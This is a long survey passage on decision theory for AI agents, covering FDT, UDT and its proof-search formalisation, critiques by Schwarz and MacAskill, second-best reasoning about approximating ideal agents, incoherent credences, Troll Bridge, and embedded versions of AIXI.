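Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sorted these theories along three axes in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation between researchers at the institute and philosophers at the funder Open Philanthropy:

- *Algorithm or physical act.* An agent can choose for one body, or for everything that runs its algorithm.
- *Conditional or causal supposition.* It can evaluate an option by conditioning on it, as in EDT, or by intervening, as in CDT.
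- *Updateless or updating.* It can evaluate options by its prior beliefs, or by its beliefs after observation.

Garrabrant thought FDT was mainly a position on the algorithm axis. Rob Bensinger, who published the conversation, said that the theory was also meant to be updateless but to leave open the choice between conditional and causal supposition, even though the paper's equations use interventions. Dai seems to disagree with the paper on this point. Soares recalled that Dai hoped an agent uncertain about logic could get logical counterfactuals from ordinary conditioning, and declined to be a co-author partly for this reason. Abram Demski said that almost everyone who had thought hard about the subject agreed on the algorithm axis, but that the other two axes were still "live debates".

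MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, made the axes formal. They give each variable in a causal diagram a parent node that represents the mechanism setting it. For the agent's act, this parent is its decision rule. Updating theories choose the act and condition on the observation, while updateless theories choose the rule and don't condition. An agent has to make both changes, since one that chose among rules after taking the virus into account would still pay. They also fold the algorithm axis into the distinction between conditional and causal supposition. An agent that conditions on its own decision already treats it as evidence about similar agents, so for that agent the algorithm axis makes no difference. This leaves six theories:

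| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| **CDT** | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| **Updating FDT** | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| **Updateless EDT** | one box | one box | cooperate |
| **Updateless CDT** | one box | one box | defect |
| **FDT** | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box because the predictor bases her guess on the agent's decision rule, so choosing a different rule would cause a different guess. It still defects against a copy, because its choice of rule has no causal effect on the copy's rule. Updating FDT cooperates with the copy but takes both transparent boxes. Causal reasoning therefore needs both of Dai's ideas, choosing policies and reasoning about one's own algorithm, to get the results in the last row of the table.

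Updateless EDT also gives the same answers as FDT in all three problems, without needing logical counterfactuals. It even refuses to pay in Evidential Blackmail, because a policy of refusing loses far less on average than a policy of paying. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only in cases that philosophers regard as badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. But an agent that is certain which policy it follows gives every other policy probability zero, so conditioning on those policies raises the same difficulty that EDT has with acts.

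### An algorithm that searches for proofs

None of this explains how to work out what would follow if an algorithm returned something else. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that uses proof instead of supposition. It takes as input the agent's algorithm, *A*(), which returns a policy, and a program for the whole world including the agent, *E*(), which returns an outcome. It searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about what programs do.

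```
1  for each outcome o, from best to worst:
2      for each policy π:
3          if Peano Arithmetic proves "if A() = π, then E() = o":
4              return π
5  return the first policy on the list
```

In the blackmail case the policies are Pay and Refuse, and the outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The world program runs *A*() twice, once as the researcher's prediction and once as the system itself. It returns 0 if the prediction is Refuse, −100 if both runs return Pay, and −150 if the prediction is Pay but the system refuses. The search goes as follows:

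1. Line 1 takes the best outcome, 0, and line 2 takes Pay. Line 3 looks for a proof that if *A*() returns Pay, the outcome is 0. But if *A*() returns Pay, the researcher releases the virus, the system pays, and the outcome is −100. There is no such proof.
2. Line 2 takes Refuse, still with outcome 0. If *A*() returns Refuse, the researcher's run of it also returns Refuse, she releases nothing, and the outcome is 0. This time line 3 finds a proof.
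3. Line 4 returns Refuse. The search never reaches −100 or −150, so line 5 has nothing to do.

The CDT agent paid because it compared −100 with −150. But the world program could return −150 only if one algorithm returned two different outputs for the same input. Soares and Fallenstein run the search on the variant with the old copy of the code, but the steps are the same.

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows that the same search solves the dilemma between copies. The outcomes are now 3, 2, 1 and 0. The search finds no proof that either move earns 3, then finds a proof that cooperating earns 2, and returns "cooperate". Nobody has to specify where the agent is or how many copies of it exist, because any proof about the world program has to account for both.

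Nobody could run this procedure in general, because checking whether a proof exists requires a halting oracle. Soares and Fallenstein find that acceptable in a definition. They are more worried about worlds with real randomness, where no policy provably leads to any particular outcome. The search can also fail when other agents are looking for proofs about what it will return, because the proofs it needs may not exist.

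### Proofs from a false premise

In ordinary logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if Peano Arithmetic can prove that *A*() does *not* return a certain policy, it can also prove, for any outcome, that if *A*() returns that policy, that outcome follows.

An agent can play High, Med or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and it always plays Low. The search begins with outcome 3, and Med happens to come before High on the list. Because Peano Arithmetic proves that the agent never plays Med, it also proves "if the agent plays Med, it gets 3", and the search returns Med as the agent's best move. If High had come first, the search would have given the right answer for an equally bad reason. In the blackmail case, if a system always refuses, the search would return paying as the best move, because it would find a proof that paying costs nothing.

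The problem disappears when the agent being evaluated is running this search, a result Soares and Fallenstein credit to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Suppose Peano Arithmetic could prove that such an agent does not return policy π. It could then also prove that π leads to the best outcome on the list. The search would stop during its first pass, either at π or at an earlier policy that also provably leads to the best outcome. It can't stop at π, because then the agent would return π, and Peano Arithmetic would have proved something false. So it stops at the earlier policy, and the agent gets the best outcome. If Peano Arithmetic can't rule out any policy in this way, the proofs the search finds describe real consequences.

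This argument also justifies the first step of the blackmail example. Paying was first on the list, so a proof that the agent never pays would have made it pay.

This is a fairly limited solution for a definition meant to cover *any* agent in any world. The search is reliable for agents that already use it, but it can give nonsense for an agent as simple as one that always plays Low. Soares and Fallenstein wonder how complicated something has to be before the question makes sense, and ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

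### Losing to a worse predictor

UDT can do badly even when all its proofs are sound. Soares and Fallenstein borrow an example from Vladimir Slepnev in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

A human plays against a UDT agent that can simulate her perfectly. She doesn't know how UDT works, but she has heard that it is a very good predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee it and settle for 1. So she writes 9, the agent writes 1, and she gets $9 to the agent's $1 despite being the worse predictor.

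The agent could safely refuse the blackmailer's demand because her decision to release the virus depended on what its algorithm returned. This human instead chose her number from a general belief about UDT, without working out what the agent would write, so a simulation of her produces 9 whichever answer the agent considers. The agent's best reply to 9 is 1. UDT protects an agent against people who work out how it would respond before they act, but it may not protect it against someone who commits to a demand without doing so. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent in this way, but they don't offer a remedy.

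### What is missing

UDT needs an account of logical counterfactuals, because proof search works only when the agent can't refute the premise. In a random world, UDT would have to calculate the expected utility given that *A*() returns π, which again means conditioning on an event of probability zero if *A*() doesn't return π. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail if a fixed algorithm returned something it doesn't return, and what else would change as a result, but they are not sure the question has an answer. Logical induction, a later method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, doesn't settle how an agent should reason about what would happen if a claim it knows to be false were true.

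FDT avoids the question by taking the diagram of dependencies as given. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the gap as technical rather than philosophical. They argue that workable methods must exist because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if some unproved conjecture were false. MacDermott and colleagues are more concerned, because nobody has described an experiment that would show what depends on an algorithm's output. A CDT agent, by contrast, could in principle learn what its acts cause from an experiment that assigns acts at random to similar agents.

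UDT and FDT both need an answer to Soares and Fallenstein's question about what counts as a copy. An opponent that acts on only a rough mental model of the agent is a harder case than an exact copy. In the 2021 conversation, Nick Beckstead, one of the Open Philanthropy philosophers, asked how many extra votes a candidate gets when one person decides to vote for them, if similar people's decisions count too. Demski said he would set aside "some" of what the voter knows, a step he called ad hoc, and then estimate how strongly the other decisions correlate with the voter's own.

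An updateless agent judges policies by its prior beliefs, so the theory needs a way to choose that prior. The problem is clearest in counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing the coin land heads.

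Now suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of the coin, and asks for the $100 if the digit is even. An agent will pay if its prior leaves the digit uncertain, but will refuse if its prior includes enough arithmetic to determine the digit, because it then knows that the $10,000 was never available. UDT doesn't specify which prior to use. An agent that uses a very early prior will make sacrifices for possibilities it has since ruled out, while one that keeps everything it knows is no longer updateless. Demski raised this as a basic problem for UDT. He also doubted that realistic agents have a prior at all, rather than a series of partly coherent states of belief.

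### Critics of FDT

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz published his reasons in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018).

Some of Schwarz's objections are mathematical. To evaluate its options, an FDT agent supposes that FDT gives outputs it doesn't give. If this works like a proof by contradiction, in which one supposes something false and derives an absurdity, then anything follows, and the agent is in the position of the agent that always plays Low. If it works in some other way, Schwarz argues, the agent's probabilities will probably stop obeying the usual rules. Joyce's theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities obey those rules, so he doubts that it covers FDT. The theorem also assumes that when an agent supposes an act, the supposed situation contains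 that act. But when an FDT agent considers refusing a blackmailer, the situation it imagines may contain no blackmail to refuse.

Schwarz wondered why an agent shouldn't instead suppose something possible, such as being the kind of agent that refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines running a different decision function. They rejected it because the predictor predicts the function the agent actually runs. The agent would still have to imagine those predictions changing, which brings back the original difficulty.

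His other objections are to FDT's advice itself. Suppose that someone can ruin you by revealing a secret, and will keep quiet if you pay her $1 once. She is very good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are certain that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. FDT says to refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks that you would be insane not to pay, because you are already being blackmailed and avoiding it "isn't on the table".

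William MacAskill's *A critique of functional decision theory* (2019) makes the point with a more extreme example. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will certainly kill you, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. If she had predicted that you would take the left one, she would have put no bomb in it. FDT still recommends the left box. MacAskill also argues that there is no sharp fact about whether two physical systems are running the same algorithm. If he is right, the missing test for "same algorithm" may not exist.

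Defenders of FDT answer that such situations almost never happen to people who follow it. Someone disposed to take the left-hand box dies once in a trillion trillion encounters and saves $100 in all the rest. A commenter under Schwarz's post argued that these cases are impossible with a perfect predictor, and too rare with an imperfect one to outweigh what FDT gains elsewhere. Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he thought the right test was how agents do in each decision problem, however they came to be in it. CDT usually wins by that standard. He admitted that he couldn't prove his test was better.

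Yudkowsky and Soares try to settle the matter by appealing to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do, not on how it reaches its decisions. They know of no fair problem in which FDT loses, though they admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Each side's idea of fairness therefore assumes its own decision theory.

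Schwarz also offers a case in which he thinks FDT doesn't win even on average. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children, although he already exists and the decision will only make him unhappy. The commenter objected that the father must have reasoned in the same way about *his* father, and so on, but the line must have started with someone. That objection applies to an endless line of FDT followers, but Schwarz's case needs only two generations and a reasonable suspicion about the father.

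These objections count most against FDT as an account of the right *act*. Soares and Fallenstein also want to know what kind of agent to build, and Schwarz concedes more on that question. He agrees that an engineer designing a selfish agent to do well over its whole lifetime might do better with FDT than with CDT, depending on the situations the agent will face. But he would rather build a CDT agent with different desires. If each player in the dilemma between copies cares about the other's payoff as much as its own, cooperating is worth 4 if the copy cooperates and 3 if it defects, while defecting is worth 3 if the copy cooperates and 2 if it defects, so a CDT agent cooperates. Similarly, a CDT agent so proud that it would rather be ruined than submit will refuse to pay blackmailers, so they have no reason to target it.

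Evolution may have done something like this with people. The solution is less appealing for someone building a machine to pursue particular goals, because it gives the machine other goals as well, and a system that prefers ruin to submission could be dangerous. Schwarz's agent would also still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He accepts this because he thinks such situations almost never arise in a world like ours. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to face them often, because programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict.

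## Why a limited agent can do worse by imitating an ideal one

Scott Garrabrant, who sorted the theories along three axes, also warned against copying an ideal reasoner. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, he described a view that he said he only partly holds. On this view, an ideal reasoner should use updateless EDT and choose for everything that runs its algorithm. For a real reasoner, the choices along all three axes are tools for getting roughly the right answer, and "naively pretending you are an ideal reasoner leads to catastrophe".

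He gave a related reason for taking causal reasoning seriously. He thought EDT seemed philosophically correct in the way that Bayesian inference is, while CDT was an uglier theory that gets the same answers under ideal conditions. But an embedded agent's beliefs never obey the Bayesian rules exactly, and he thought CDT was closer to having a structure that can get the right answer from faulty beliefs. So CDT might be the better theory for such an agent to use, even if it defines a good decision incorrectly. Garrabrant didn't regard adjusting for faulty beliefs as a mere hack, because falling short of the ideal is part of being an embedded agent.

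Abram Demski named this "Scott's Paradox" and expected it to disappear. He thought a true ideal of rationality should give sound advice to embedded agents, and that existing ideals are very far from doing so. He took as his model logical induction, which has mathematical guarantees about the quality of its beliefs and could run on a large but finite computer. Garrabrant doubted that any standard for embedded agents would be nearly as ideal as Bayesianism.

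Both accept that following an ideal can harm an agent that doesn't live up to it. This is puzzling at first, because we expect an approximation of something good to be nearly as good.

### The theory of the second best

Economists ran into the same puzzle in the 1950s. An economy is efficient if it meets a list of conditions, such as that firms compete and polluters pay for the damage they do. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956) that when something prevents one condition from holding, the best arrangement still available generally departs from the others too. A government that can't secure every condition can therefore make things worse by securing more of them.

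Suppose that buyers will pay 10 − *x* for the *x*-th unit of some product. Each unit costs 2 to make and does 4 worth of damage to the neighbours. The net benefit to everyone of producing *q* units is

$$\int_0^q (10-x-2-4)\,dx \;=\; 4q-\tfrac{1}{2}q^2,$$

which is greatest at *q* = 4, where it equals 8. Competing firms expand until the price falls to their own cost per unit. A monopolist restricts output to keep the price up. The net benefit depends on which kind of industry there is and on whether the government charges for the damage:

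| | No charge for damage | Charge of 4 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| **Monopoly** | 8 (4 units) | 6 (2 units) |
| **Competition** | 0 (8 units) | 8 (4 units) |

Competition and the charge together produce the ideal result. But if the government can't impose the charge, breaking up the monopoly eliminates the whole benefit. With these numbers, the monopolist's restraint was exactly making up for the missing charge.

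The same thing can happen inside an agent, because each part of an ideal procedure may be good only when the others are in place. But Lipsey and Lancaster's result doesn't imply that partial imitation usually does harm. If two faults don't interact, correcting either one helps. An engineer therefore needs to know how a machine's faults interact, and a description of the ideal agent doesn't include that information.

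### Professor Procrastinate

In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a case in which the interacting parts are one person's choices. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. Procrastinate is the best person for the job, and the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will probably keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, the editor will find someone less qualified who will get it done.

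Suppose a review by the professor is worth 10, a review by the other person 4, and no review 0. If there is a 20% chance that he will write the review after accepting, accepting is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. Declining is worth 4, so it seems he should decline.

Jackson and Pargetter conclude that the professor should decline to review the book. Their position, called *actualism*, judges an option by what would in fact follow if the agent took it, including the agent's own later failings. An ideal professor would accept and then write the review. The real professor can easily accept too, but accepting is worth little without writing the review.

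*Possibilists* judge an option by the best course of action that includes it and that the agent can carry out. The professor can accept and write the review, and he can't do that without accepting, so they conclude that he ought to accept. They don't think his laziness would excuse him from that duty. Jackson and Pargetter answer that he ought to accept and write, but ought not to accept. They therefore have to deny that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

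The possibilist reply is fairly persuasive when the agent could sit down and write, but it matters less for limits that an agent can't overcome by trying. A program with one second to choose a chess move can't search the whole tree, so a possibilist wouldn't count a full search among its options. An engineer who has to predict how well a machine will do needs the actualist's figure of 2, whatever the professor's duty may be.

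The best advice can also change suddenly as an agent improves. Accepting becomes the better option once the professor's chance of writing passes 40%. Below that point, the professor should decline, even though an ideal professor would accept. The value of updateless reasoning can similarly depend on how reliable the agent is. Paying in counterfactual mugging is worthwhile only if the predictor recognises the agent as one that pays, so an agent too erratic for her to recognise would lose its $100 for nothing.

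### Closeness in procedure and closeness in results

The ideal professor accepts and writes. Accepting without writing matches one of these steps and is worth 0, while declining matches neither and is worth 4. The closer imitation of the ideal therefore gives a worse result.

Closeness in results does guarantee a small loss. Let *V*(*a*) be the value of option *a* to the agent that will actually take it, allowing for its later mistakes, and let *V̂*(*a*) be the agent's estimate. Suppose that every estimate is within ε of the truth. The agent picks *a′*, the option with the highest estimate, when the best option is really *a\**. Then

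$$V(a') \;\ge\; \hat V(a')-\varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat V(a^*)-\varepsilon \;\ge\; V(a^*)-2\varepsilon .$$

The outer steps hold because the estimates are accurate, and the middle one holds because the agent picked the option with the highest estimate. The agent therefore loses at most 2ε, whether its estimates came from a deep search or a rule of thumb. If the professor's estimates are within half a unit, he values accepting at 2.5 at most and declining at 3.5 at least, so he declines. But if he values accepting at 10, as an ideal professor would, his estimate is wrong by 8 and the guarantee is useless to him.

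This complicates the chess analogy used to argue for defining the ideal decision first. Shannon's value *v* assumes that both sides play perfectly from then on. Suppose a weak player can choose between a safe draw and a position that is theoretically won, but only by a long series of exact moves. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the player finds the winning moves 30% of the time and otherwise loses, the won position is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 to that player. A player who used the exact values of *v* to make this one choice would pick the won position and do worse on average than by taking the draw.

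Soares planned to judge practical heuristics by how well they approximate the ideal solution. The plan is sound if that means comparing a limited machine's results with the best available. If it means making the machine's reasoning resemble the ideal agent's, it runs into Lipsey and Lancaster's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that bounded versions of the theories will rank in the same order as the originals. That would be reasonable if an agent's results always worsened gradually as small errors entered its reasoning, but sometimes they don't.

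### When it helps to become less incoherent

Philosophers have studied approximation most carefully for belief. Staffel (2017), in *Should I pretend I'm perfect?*, starts from the familiar point that ideal decision rules can be disastrous for non-ideal agents. She shows that ideal rules for forming new degrees of belief also don't always give such agents the best outcome.

In an example discussed by Schwarz, the critic of FDT, an ideal reasoner is certain that 23 × 17 = 391, and no evidence can change its mind. Schwarz thinks that a real person who learns she has probably miscalculated should usually become less confident in her answer, even if it was correct. If she copied the ideal reasoner's certainty, she would be just as sure of her mistakes as of her correct answers.

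Staffel has also asked when it helps to get *closer* to the ideal. Degrees of belief, or *credences*, are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. Someone with incoherent credences is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each seem fair to her but that together lose money whatever happens. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, measure a person's incoherence by the total amount her credences would have to change to become coherent:

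$$I(c)=\min_{c^*\ \text{coherent}}\ \sum_i |c(A_i)-c^*(A_i)|$$

Here *c*(*A*ᵢ) is her credence in the claim *A*ᵢ. If no bet has a stake of more than $1, this number is also the most, in dollars, that a bookmaker can be sure of winning from her.

In one of their examples, adapted here to the weather, someone gives 40% to "it rains and the match goes ahead", 40% to "it rains and the match is off", 90% to rain and 10% to no rain. The first two figures should add up to the third. She sells a bookmaker a $1 bet on each of the first two claims for 40 cents each, and buys a $1 bet on rain for 90 cents. If it rains, she wins $1 on the bet she bought and owes $1 on one of the bets she sold. If it doesn't, no bet pays out. Either way she loses 10 cents, because she paid 90 cents and took in 80. Her credences are also 0.1 away from coherence, since raising each 40% to 45%, a total change of 0.1, would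 fix them.

An incoherent person doesn't have to fix all her credences before she can reason sensibly. Staffel has shown that she can always form a credence about something new without becoming more incoherent, but she needs to choose a value that fits one of the nearest coherent sets of credences. De Bona and Staffel extend this to plans for learning. If she plans to give the match a 50% chance on learning that it will rain, a bookmaker can still win only 10 cents from her. If she plans to give it 30%, he can win 23 cents. Any planned credence between 4/9 and 5/9 adds nothing to her losses.

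Applying the ideal rule mechanically works less well. A coherent reasoner who learns that it will rain finds her new credence in the match by dividing her credence in "rain and match" by her credence in rain. The person in the example would get 0.4 ÷ 0.9 = 4/9 for the match going ahead, and the same for its being off. These add up to 8/9, so a bookmaker can now win 11 cents instead of 10. If she had learned that it would stay dry, the same rule would have removed the incoherence among her four original credences. Boris Babic objects to Staffel's programme because Bayesian updating can make an incoherent agent more or less coherent depending on what it observes, so comparisons of rationality between such agents depend too much on luck.

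De Bona and Staffel conclude instead that incoherent people need a different test for updates. They propose that a good plan for learning doesn't make a person more incoherent. They don't offer this as a step-by-step method, and they allow exceptions. A person who discovers which mistake made her credences incoherent should correct it, even if the correction fails their test.

Reducing incoherence can also make credences more accurate. De Bona and Staffel proved in earlier work that moving credences straight towards the nearest coherent ones, on a suitable measure of distance, makes them more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be. Other ways of reducing incoherence don't guarantee this. Staffel builds on such results in her book *Unsettled Thoughts*. As Elizabeth Jackson describes Staffel's view in *Settling the Unsettled*, becoming more rational is like learning a language, where partial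 success brings part of the benefit, rather than like applying for a dream job, where the runner-up gets nothing.

Jason Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, finds a gap in this picture. Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. He gives heads 20%, which is right, but he also gives tails 20%. A bookmaker can buy a $1 bet on each from him for 20 cents and be sure of winning 60 cents. The nearest coherent credences are 50% for each, and moving towards them makes Joshua more accurate on the usual scoring method and harder to exploit. But suppose he then has to choose between two options:

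| | Heads | Tails | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **F** | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| **G** | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

G is the better choice whenever the chance of heads is below one third. If Joshua uses his original 20% credence in heads, he chooses G and can expect 4.6. After moving it to 50%, he chooses F and can expect 3.8. His original credence in tails would also have led him to F, and moving it to 50% doesn't change that. Moving towards the nearest coherent credences therefore makes his good credence worse without improving the bad one enough to change his choice. Moving towards 20% for heads and 80% for tails would have made him equally coherent and improved his choices.

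Konek concludes that immunity to bookmakers is a poor measure of how well someone's credences guide action. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster can both be perfectly coherent. He proposes instead to score credences by the value of the choices they lead to, and proves that if this score is similar enough to the score for accuracy, some route towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both. The argument for approximating the ideal therefore works if one measures distance from it by something that tracks results.

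Staffel can reply that she recommended moving towards the nearest coherent credences only for people with nothing else to go on, whereas Joshua knows the coin's bias. She also presents her theory as a way of evaluating thinkers from outside, and says particular people can't use it to work out how to change their minds. Jackson found this limit slightly disappointing in a book about non-ideal thinkers. This limit means that an engineer can't get a procedure for a limited machine from Staffel's results alone.

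### A self-confirming mistake

The cosmic-ray case that Soares and Fallenstein used against EDT also shows how an agent's own limitations can make EDT harmful to run. Keep the earlier values of 6 for the worse act, 10 for the better one and 8 for repairs, and suppose that the rays strike one agent in a million and always make it take the better act. Let *q* be the chance that an undamaged agent takes the better act. EDT then values that act at

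$$10-8\times\frac{0.000001}{0.000001+0.999999\,q}$$

If *q* is zero, the value is 2. The agent takes the worse act, *q* stays at zero, and the agent never observes any evidence that its estimate is misleading. If it ever took the better act, it would pay a large sum to have itself reset. But if *q* is one in a thousand, the value is about 9.99 and EDT recommends the better act. The formula therefore favors the better act only for agents that already sometimes take it.

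An engineer could fix the agent by making it occasionally choose at random, since its good choices would then usually have nothing to do with cosmic rays. A CDT agent doesn't need this fix, because it ignores what might have caused its act, compares 10 with 6 and takes the better act. This fits Garrabrant's suggestion that causal reasoning is useful as a correction for agents with imperfect beliefs about themselves.

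### Troll Bridge

Random choices don't help in a problem called Troll Bridge. Sam Eisenstat found the main results, and Demski wrote them up. An agent can cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10, or wade through a stream, for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses the bridge for a "dumb reason", such as faulty logic, a troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it, for a payoff of −10.

In the simplest version, the agent relies on Peano Arithmetic, the axioms used in the proof search described earlier. It crosses if it finds a proof that crossing earns 10, and otherwise takes the stream. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent, meaning that its axioms prove a contradiction. Hardly anyone believes they are inconsistent, so the bridge is almost certainly safe.

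The agent's reasoning depends on Löb's theorem. This says that if one can prove in Peano Arithmetic that "if there is a proof of *S*, then *S* is true", one can also prove *S* itself. Let *S* be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that there is a proof of *S*, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing earns 10. So there are proofs that crossing earns 10 and that it earns −10.
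3. By following the agent's program, one can also prove that it crosses. Together these proofs show that the agent gets both 10 and −10, which is a contradiction, so Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if there is a proof of *S*, then *S* is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of *S*.

The agent finds this proof and takes the stream. One can defend its decision, because it acts only on proofs, and Kurt Gödel showed that nobody can prove Peano Arithmetic's consistency within Peano Arithmetic unless Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. But the agent has also become certain, without good reason, that the bridge would have blown up.

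A second version turns this odd belief into a plain mistake. The agent uses EDT and weighs risks, and it gives probability zero to anything it can disprove. To avoid applying EDT to acts with probability zero, the designer adds a *chicken rule*, which makes the agent do anything it becomes certain it won't do. If the agent crosses because of this rule, the troll blows up the bridge.

Suppose the agent has proved that crossing leads to −10. It would then prefer the stream, so only the chicken rule could make it cross. If it crossed for that reason, the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would lead to −10. So a proof that crossing is bad would make crossing bad, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent therefore refuses to cross. It would refuse even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a unit and a safe crossing still gained it 10, because it is certain the bridge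 would explode if it crossed.

The designer added the chicken rule to fix one departure from the ideal, but the rule exposed the agent to the troll. Removing the rule would bring back the earlier problem with proofs from false premises. Replacing it with random experiments does not help either, because the troll can treat a random crossing as another dumb reason.

Better reasoning can make the agent worse off. An agent that uses logical induction and makes occasional random choices might cross the bridge many times, earning 10 each time, then find the proof and stop crossing. An agent whose beliefs follow logic more loosely may avoid the argument, but making its beliefs more logical could cause it to fail. A simple trial-and-error learner that never reasons about its own program will keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

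Limited computing power doesn't necessarily protect an agent either. The argument applies to any agent that accepts the proofs it can see and eventually sees this one. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. He applies it to programs that write proofs about one another, but the result suggests that arguments of this kind can also apply to agents with limited time.

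One reader of Demski's account thought the agent was being sensible, because if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea and therefore proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski replied with a comparison to chess. A player considering an unusual move shouldn't begin by assuming that she must be insane to make it. If she did, she would expect to play the rest of the game badly and might reject a good move merely because she wouldn't normally make it.

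Demski doesn't expect such trolls to be common, and he allows that the problem may be too hard for any theory. He uses it to test accounts of what would happen if an agent acted differently. In the 2021 exchange he said that EDT fails the test and that variants of FDT often pass it. But in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* he argues that EDT gives the correct counterfactuals, because he can construct a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. He still calls Troll Bridge "real and concerning" there, and admits that EDT agents do silly things in it. By the standard he set in his reply to Garrabrant, EDT is not yet a true ideal, since an embedded agent that followed it could be persuaded not to cross a safe bridge.

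## Standards of rationality that a finite machine can meet

AIXI falls short of the ideal Demski hoped for because no machine can run it and it treats itself as outside its world. Some researchers have tried to modify AIXI so that it is part of its world. Others start with a machine of fixed speed and memory and ask how well it could possibly do.

### AIXI and attempts to repair it

AIXI builds on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It combines the forecasts of all the environment programs *ν* into one, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit in its length ℓ(*ν*):

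$$\xi(e\,\|\,a)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-\ell(\nu)}\,\nu(e\,\|\,a)$$

Here *ν*(*e* ‖ *a*) is the probability that the environment produces the observations and rewards *e* if the agent takes the actions *a*. A program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the other's weight, and programs that predict badly lose weight as evidence comes in. AIXI takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward under *ξ*.

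Computing *ξ* exactly would require knowing which programs will go on to produce more output, which no program can determine in general. AIXI is therefore harder to compute than any of the environments it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the world contains a second AIXI, the true environment is not among those the first one considers. Two AIXI agents therefore could not represent each other correctly, let alone decide whether to cooperate.

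The most direct repair is to assume that one program generates everything, including the agent's own actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It treats its actions as evidence about which program is running the world, so it reasons roughly as EDT recommends. They prove that it can fail to learn a very easy environment, in which each reward is 0 or 1 and equals the action just taken. For some sequences of actions, it never becomes reliably confident of the next reward. The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself, so nobody knows whether the failure would affect it in practice. Rescaling its probabilities to sum to 1 removes the problem in environments without randomness.

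A more thorough repair uses a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Each question asks whether a program will output 1 with probability above some number *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, which avoids paradox. For example, a program might ask whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle says "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

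With such an oracle, a version of AIXI can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's behaviour, although nobody can tell when they have settled. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this result beyond binary data to cover agents learning about one another in a wider range of games.

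*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that a reflective predictor can also learn rules that cover only part of its data. Suppose every second bit repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable rule. Solomonoff's original predictor can miss this pattern, and joint AIXI fails on it too, but the reflective predictor learns it. The result concerns prediction and doesn't settle how an agent should choose.

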